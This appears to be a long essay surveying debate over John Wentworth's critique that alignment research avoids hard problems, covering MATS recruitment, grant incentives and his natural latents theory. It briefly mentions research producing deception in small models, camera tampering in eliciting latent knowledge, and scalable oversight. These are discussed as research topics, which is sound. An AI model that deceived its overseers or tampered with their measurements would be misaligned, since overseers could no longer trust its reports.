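The two sources count different groups of people. Arb Research's figure of over 500 includes the companies' post-training teams, while the *Field Growth Analysis* counts only 15 FTEs at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. The analysis's figures are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. Arb Research acknowledges that its count mostly captures legible work on legible problems, so both counts probably miss some of the people Wentworth would most like to find.

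He also objects to less of the field than the first table might suggest. In the discussion of the postmortem, he said he doesn't count interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, as prosaic alignment. He thinks 90% of it is poor, but said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times more time than there seems to be. I added up the entries in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* and found that interpretability organisations account for about 122 FTEs, or a fifth of the field.

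The same list includes ten agent foundations researchers at MIRI, whose technical work is listed as ending in 2024. Vanessa Kosoy, who does mathematical alignment research, thought Wentworth had left out MIRI's role. MIRI pioneered agent foundations, and when it essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. On her account, MIRI's pessimism caused some of the damage that Wentworth attributes to selection and flinching.

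### Who comes in

Wentworth mainly blames recruitment. He believes most newcomers arrived through student clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view don't know enough to see how to start on the hard problems.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that this was wrong for his programme. He said that only about 20% of recent participants were undergraduates, and that student groups ranked behind several other sources of applicants, with personal recommendations first. The 20% figure alone wouldn't refute Wentworth, since people can join a student group as undergraduates and enter MATS after graduating, but the ranking is harder for him to explain.

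Newer figures cover applicants only. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants at bachelor's level falls from 44% in the sixth cohort to 35% in the ninth, while the share at doctoral level rises from 20% to 28%. MATS concludes that the bachelor's share has grown, but its own table shows a decline. In the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, the doctoral share drops to 8%, but the listed levels add up to only 75%, so missing data may explain the drop.

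The way MATS chose that cohort may matter more than who applied. About 2,200 people did, for roughly 120 places. Language models graded the applications, and on the track for experimental research MATS combined the grades like this:

score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics is 7% of the total. Relevance is 1 for research experience close to the applicant's chosen projects, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. A first-rate physicist whose research counts as distant would lose 20 points out of 100 and could recover at most seven through brilliant mathematics. This scoring favours people whose backgrounds already match the field, before any grant comes up for renewal, though it may be a sensible way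 to staff machine-learning experiments, and theorists have their own track.

MATS's *summer 2026* page lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest programme yet. That is equal to about a fifth of the technical field as the *Field Growth Analysis* counts it. The fellows spend June to August on a project, and MATS then offers some of them an extension of six months or more, which is close to the timetable in the story of Alice and Bob. One physics PhD student who read the postmortem said their only lead was to apply to MATS, which sounded like a great way to end up doing streetlight research.

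### Would physicists do better?

Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the intelligence and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see ways to start on them right away, so they have no reason to avoid them and produce enough to keep their funding. He cites the attendees of ILIAD, a 2024 conference on alignment theory. But people who travel to a theory conference have usually found something to work on already, so their success doesn't show how a typical physicist would fare.

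He doesn't have the degree himself and doesn't insist on it, because he thinks self-study can supply most of the knowledge. He is less hopeful about short courses. He thought highly of the summer 2022 MATS program, but by the postmortem he had concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has recruited for AI safety in France, doubted that the plan would work because he had tried something similar with olympiad prizewinners and students from one of the country's best schools. Most of the people who later did well in the field were others who were strongly motivated, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. Elsewhere in the thread, Wentworth explained that he had named physicists mainly for their broad knowledge of applied mathematics, rather than their raw intelligence. He thought people usually start making progress on a problem by noticing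 that it resembles one they know and borrowing the tools that worked there. Young prizewinners may not have that breadth, so Segerie's experience counts against recruiting for talent more than against recruiting for knowledge. Still, his evidence comes from an actual attempt, while the outcome of Wentworth's proposal isn't yet known.

Another commenter thought the scarce quality was a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before special relativity. A sceptic replied that he had yet to see promising work of this kind from anyone who wasn't also visibly very clever.

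Kosoy agreed that most contributors need skills at doctoral level or above. She saw the appeal of physics, which teaches people to connect mathematics to the world, but her own programme could also use strong mathematicians without that training. She also supported Wentworth's last proposal, that people working on the hard problems should form a mostly separate community. He fears that otherwise they will learn to value what the existing field already rewards. Separation would protect unfashionable work, but it would also distance researchers from the outsiders most likely to object when that work goes wrong.

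### Changing the incentives instead

Several researchers thought new recruits would soon behave like the old ones. Thomas Kwa blamed incentives more than recruitment, and Linda Linsefors pointed to short grants, which make it risky to spend months on something that may yield nothing. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thought a "roughly equally 'central' problem" was the incentives around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest philanthropic funder.

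Kulveit later gave an example from his own group. In early 2023 its members discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. They didn't publish any of these ideas because they wanted to avoid speeding up AI, and they kept working on theory. They got almost no credit for this restraint, and until 2025 the group struggled to keep people and raise money. Kulveit thinks incentives like these gradually change what people believe as well as what they do, and that clever people merely produce better justifications. Wentworth agreed that this describes most people, but said whenever he feels the pull of mainstream status, something in him screams "IT'S A TRAP!" Kulveit doubted that most people could live that way for long.

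This is close to Wentworth's own selection model, in which funders reward whatever they can measure, but the two differ on what to change. In the invented example, recruits with traction would raise the 20% renewal rate, while longer grants would mean fewer reviews. If the funder reviewed people once after three rounds instead of after every round, 20 of the original 100 people on hard problems would remain instead of fewer than one. Over those three rounds, the funder would pay for 300 person-rounds of work on hard problems instead of 124, but its total bill would rise from 368 person-rounds to 600. Much of the extra money would go to people who are making no progress.

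Funders could also pay for illegible work directly, if they could tell whether a researcher is struggling because the problem is hard or for some other reason. Commenters on the postmortem recognized this difficulty, but most had no solution. One proposed a prediction market in which people bet on how a trusted judge will later rate a piece of work, so that funders can use the price as an early forecast. But the forecast can be no better than the judge's ratings. In Baig and colleagues' experiment, safety researchers who hadn't yet talked agreed little more often than chance, so traders would largely be betting on who was chosen as judge. Hubinger's "sort of a tenure" avoids this problem because funders trust the person instead of rating the project. It worked for Wentworth because he already had a reputation, which Alice, a few months into her first grant, does not have.

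## Is it a mistake to work on problems that look solvable?

Funders who favour easy problems do harm only if solving those problems doesn't help with the hard ones. Wentworth's best argument that it doesn't help is about engineering in general. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) writes that engineering mostly works well where people already have a solid theory of the foundations. Without a theory to narrow the options, trial and error tends to go badly because there are too many things to try. His example is a glider that never reaches the moon. An engineer who measures range will see each glider fly farther than the last, and may never learn that wings don't work without air.

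In the discussion of the postmortem, Wentworth gave a test for recognising such work. He asks whether it is general enough to matter after the rest of alignment is solved, since solving it will change many things in ways nobody can yet predict. A training recipe that makes one family of chatbots less sycophantic would probably fail this test, while a theorem about what any observer can predict about a gas would pass. The test is sensible, but a result can pass it by holding for every possible mind and still not help anyone align one. Anyone who applies the test also has to guess what the rest of the solution will look like.

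### Simpler problems and working machines

Thomas Kwa replied that people solve hard problems by simplifying them, so starting with the tractable part is often good judgement. Wentworth had listed simplifying assumptions among the excuses people make when they flinch from hard problems, but his own favourite example is the ideal gas, one of the simplest physical systems.

A simplified problem is worth working on if it keeps the difficulty of the original. An observer of an ideal gas still loses track of nearly everything about it, which is the effect Wentworth wants to explain. But an experiment on eliciting latent knowledge leaves out the reason the problem is hard if nobody can tamper with the camera. People can apply this test only if they agree on where the difficulty lies, and Kwa also said that theorists disagree about which problems are the core ones.

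Ryan Kidd pointed out that the theoretical objections to ELK and debate aren't proofs of impossibility. That is a reason to keep both topics open, but Wentworth could accept Kidd's point and still expect both to fail.

Another participant cited a 2017 remark by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, that the steam engine came before thermodynamics. It did, by more than a century. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the founding work of thermodynamics in 1824. Even the thermometer, Wentworth's own model for what a measure of abstraction might do, is older than a correct theory of heat. But boilers burst for decades, and engineers learned from those failures. LeCun's example is a good guide if early alignment failures are small enough to learn from. Wentworth and others who expect the decisive failure to come without warning,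 or to leave nobody able to correct it, have less reason to follow it.

### Leo Gao's analogy

Leo Gao, then working on alignment at OpenAI, sympathized with the view that most prosaic alignment work is streetlighting, but he didn't think the whole field was misdirected. He compared it with research on making AI more capable. Specialists in language and vision used to insist that neural networks learned syntax without meaning, so building bigger ones was no progress toward real intelligence. They were right that the networks were shallow and had trouble with simple reasoning, but wrong to conclude that nobody was making progress. Gao thought at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were useless for general AI, yet the field was advancing alarmingly fast.

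Wentworth agreed that 90% of anything is poor, but complained that in alignment the poor work is also the work that spreads. Gao answered that this had been true of capabilities too. Academics looked down on making models bigger because it wasn't novel, many of them disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on scaling laws when it came out. When GPT-2 wrote a news story about unicorns, nobody could tell whether it was a step toward general AI or an amusement.

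Gao was right about capabilities. Work on the early networks, whatever their limitations, led to the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The agents' best methods beat the human researchers' ideas.

Today's alignment research may not turn out as well. Academic fashion couldn't hold scaling back for long, because bigger models visibly did better on tests, and people later paid to use them. Alignment researchers have no comparable test of whether a system much smarter than they are will be safe, so good ideas could stay neglected, and bad ones popular, for much longer.

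Gao suggested that interpretability might be in the position GPT-2 once was, either the start of what eventually works or a dead end. Wentworth basically agreed. He said interpretability was much closer to what he imagines a field without streetlighting would look like, and that its fashions didn't seem too bad. Gao then named four more kinds of work that he considered plausibly good:

- "model organisms", in which researchers try to produce a feared fault, such as deception, in a small model with as little help as possible;
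- the study of why networks sometimes apply what they have learned correctly in new situations and sometimes don't;
- reward models, which score an AI's behaviour during training, that avoid catastrophic errors even when an AI optimises hard against them;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI more capable than they are, including debate.

Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, even indirectly through AI that does alignment research. He acknowledged that useful versions might exist, but said he had never heard of anyone working on one. He also acknowledged that frightening demonstrations could serve as political propaganda. He later made an exception for singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning that he considers relevant to interpretability.

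Several people wanted Wentworth to give reasons for his criticisms. One pointed out that anyone who hands alignment research to an AI will need some way to oversee it, and so should want to know how each method fails. In his 2025 update, Wentworth expects human understanding to be the main limit on using AI for this, because somebody has to tell real progress from "slop". Scalable oversight researchers are working on that problem, so he needs an argument against their methods. Another commenter complained that critics like Wentworth repeat one general objection, often seemingly without reading the papers, although the researchers will often discuss how their work could fail.

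Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, the conference Wentworth had praised, found blanket dismissals silly. He thought that in many possible futures, theory might fail or come too late while prosaic ideas succeed. One reply to him made a stronger case for theory than Wentworth's "basically useless" verdict. It granted that prosaic work is valuable, but argued that an extra researcher adds more in theory because so many people already do prosaic work. By one count, agent foundations makes up about 1% of the technical field, so this argument requires only a modest belief in theory and doesn't depend on showing that debate is worthless.

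### Experiments and careful argument

Nate Showell and others replied that theorizing without experiments is the real streetlighting. One commenter, who said he didn't fully endorse his own polemic, thought theorists' toy models made claims about the real world look more rigorous than they were. He argued that for every model that captures a complex system, a million similar ones don't, and that only testing them against reality can show which is which. He also explained physicists' progress differently, saying that they can usually test their theories. Where they can't, as in string theory, he said they keep arguing about whether the work deserves funding.

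Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answered that careful argument also gives feedback, as it does in higher mathematics. In a related discussion, a participant added that an experiment can examine the wrong thing. For example, a person could watch a computer's memory capacitors flicker for years without learning what an operating system does. Someone else asked about heredity, where biologists came to understand family resemblance by studying genes, a lower level than noses and eyebrows.

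Wentworth does claim that he can check his mathematics against ordinary physical systems, since abstractions should appear there if they are natural. For example, he observes that nearly all technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency charts, have the same form, roughly boxes joined by wires. He asks whether this form suits all high-level descriptions of the world. A reader suggested that the form is common because people draw only what people can follow. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C would need countless arrows, so chemists run a simulation instead.

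That is useful feedback, and getting it didn't require a laboratory. The diagrams may reflect the limits of human minds more than the structure of the world. This kind of criticism works best against a claim precise enough to have a counterexample, so it matters how precisely Wentworth states his own theory.

### Natural latents

*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) outlines what Wentworth wants the theory for. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to make interpretability reliable. They would then look through an AI's internal concepts for a good goal and point the AI's own problem-solving at it, a step he calls "Retarget the Search". This works only if the AI has concepts that people share.

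Wentworth's standard example of a concept that any mind should share is a gas in a box. Every time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their velocities multiplies. If it only doubled, thirty collisions would make it about a billion times larger. Before long, no observer, not even a superintelligence, can predict anything from what they knew of the individual molecules. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box, still help. Because this follows from how the gas behaves, every observer who wants to predict it ends up using these quantities, whatever the observer's mind is like.

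Natural latents extend this idea to other systems. Divide a system into parts X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- **Mediation:** once an observer knows Λ, no part carries further information about the others, so P(X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × … × P(X<sub>n</sub> | Λ).
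- **Redundancy:** an observer can work out Λ from any one part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a box roughly meets both conditions. An observer can estimate it from either half of the box, and once they know it, they can learn nothing more about the molecules on the right from those on the left.

These conditions matter because they force observers to agree. Suppose a second observer finds another variable, Λ′, that also meets both. She can compute Λ′ from X<sub>1</sub> alone or from X<sub>2</sub> alone, and must get the same answer. But X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ, and two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither can vary. So Λ determines Λ′, and by the same argument Λ′ determines Λ, which means the two observers have found the same concept.

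Wentworth calls natural latents a "major foothold" and says one could reasonably argue that they are the only rigorous one on the core problem so far. He spent most of 2023 and 2024 on them. In 2025 he turned mainly to finding the next foothold, a search he describes as wide open. He doesn't yet know what form minds should use to represent the information that natural latents pick out, or how to derive laws that connect high-level quantities, like the gas laws. He also can't efficiently generate realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary. He understands even less about how a neural network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings.

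### How others judge this research

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique, *Natural Abstractions*, in March 2023, before most of the work on natural latents. They thought the subject was important and were glad somebody was studying it, but they didn't accept Wentworth's claim that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

One of their objections was that information theory ignores how hard information is to extract. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Two minds could likewise hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. They also showed that the result depends on how one divides up the system. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either one reveals the side. But if one describes the same pair by its midpoint and the distance between the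 particles, this redundancy disappears. The agreement argument for natural latents has the same weakness, since both observers must start from the same parts.

Chan, Lang and Jenner added that no theorem yet showed that different minds converge on the same abstractions. Several results held only at infinite distance, whereas useful concepts mostly apply at moderate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that a short summary captures whatever matters far away, but the theorems didn't address the summary's length. He conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited".

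Their complaint about experiments is harder to answer. Wentworth considers the natural abstraction hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he seemed optimistic about testing it soon. By March 2023 he had run no major test, and he reports none in his 2025 update.

Mathematical feedback hadn't worked well either. He told the critics that one of his published theorems had a faulty proof sketch, and a proof he had mentioned in 2022 apparently failed. In one post he had set the subtleties aside, "hoping a mathematician comes along to clean it up later", and no one had done so. Benson-Tilsen's comparison with higher mathematics assumes that people state their claims exactly enough for others to refute them. Even a correct proof doesn't show that the theorem is about the right thing.

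Some of the gaps have narrowed. The critics observed that the mathematics lumped all redundant information together, and Wentworth now reports that natural latents can to some extent separate components, such as the wires and transistors of a circuit. But the question of how minds represent information, which the critics raised in 2023, was still on his list of open problems at the end of 2025.

Wentworth recommends an essay by Nate Soares to people who doubt that the field is streetlighting. Soares praised Wentworth for having a vision for solving the whole problem, but found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming whenever I look closely". People who agree that most of the field avoids the hard problems can still disagree about whether one of them is making progress on those problems.

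One reader of the 2025 update thought Wentworth's progress had been slow, given how close he had said he was. The reader, who hadn't followed the work in detail since summer 2024, compared him to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. The reader also doubted that an AI would share concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds are built. If so, the gas is an unusually favourable example, because chaos erases the same details for every observer.

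Another reader guessed that about 10,000 people in history, or perhaps nearer 1,000, had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts, and so doubted that a definitive theory was close. This reader also questioned whether anyone could retarget a whole mind, giving the example of a person alone on an island for fifty years who has been edited to keep working on one problem in number theory. The reader argued that anyone who thinks freely enough to solve the problem will also wonder why they are bothering. A third reader replied that people can easily make good plans for goals they don't have, which suggests that planning ability is fairly easy to redirect, at least for a short time.

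Both sceptics still think highly of Wentworth. One ranks him third in alignment philosophy, behind Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and the other puts him "very likely in the top 10" for the understanding of alignment he has shown in public. Like Hubinger with his "sort of a tenure" remark, they judge the researcher separately from his results.

One of the three critics later wrote that he stood by the critique and that people seemed to discuss natural abstractions less than before. He guessed that Wentworth was writing less about the subject and no longer taught it at MATS, and that people were more excited about newer directions. We would expect that shift if Wentworth's account of selection is right, but we would also expect it if researchers had looked at the theory and decided it wasn't getting far.

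### Two reviews of the postmortem

LessWrong users later reviewed the forum's posts from 2024, and two of them reached opposite verdicts on *The Field of AI Alignment*. One gave it −4 and considered it unhelpful overall. This reviewer thought that the title was needlessly provocative, that the linked essays were not enough to support the post's premise, and that the post was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting was correct prioritisation by tractability, and that most work in many fields is poor, as Gao had argued. The reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to believe alignment is easy, but thought 80% of the post was Wentworth complaining that the average researcher doesn't share his taste for physics-style research.

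The other reviewer paid the post little attention when it came out, but on rereading it found its accounts of streetlighting, recruitment and flinching insightful. They gave it +4 rather than +9 because Wentworth reasons backward from one big problem that researchers must confront. They think people can also do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and research taste, and that the field would do better to aim for deep scientific understanding than to see itself as solving a given problem.
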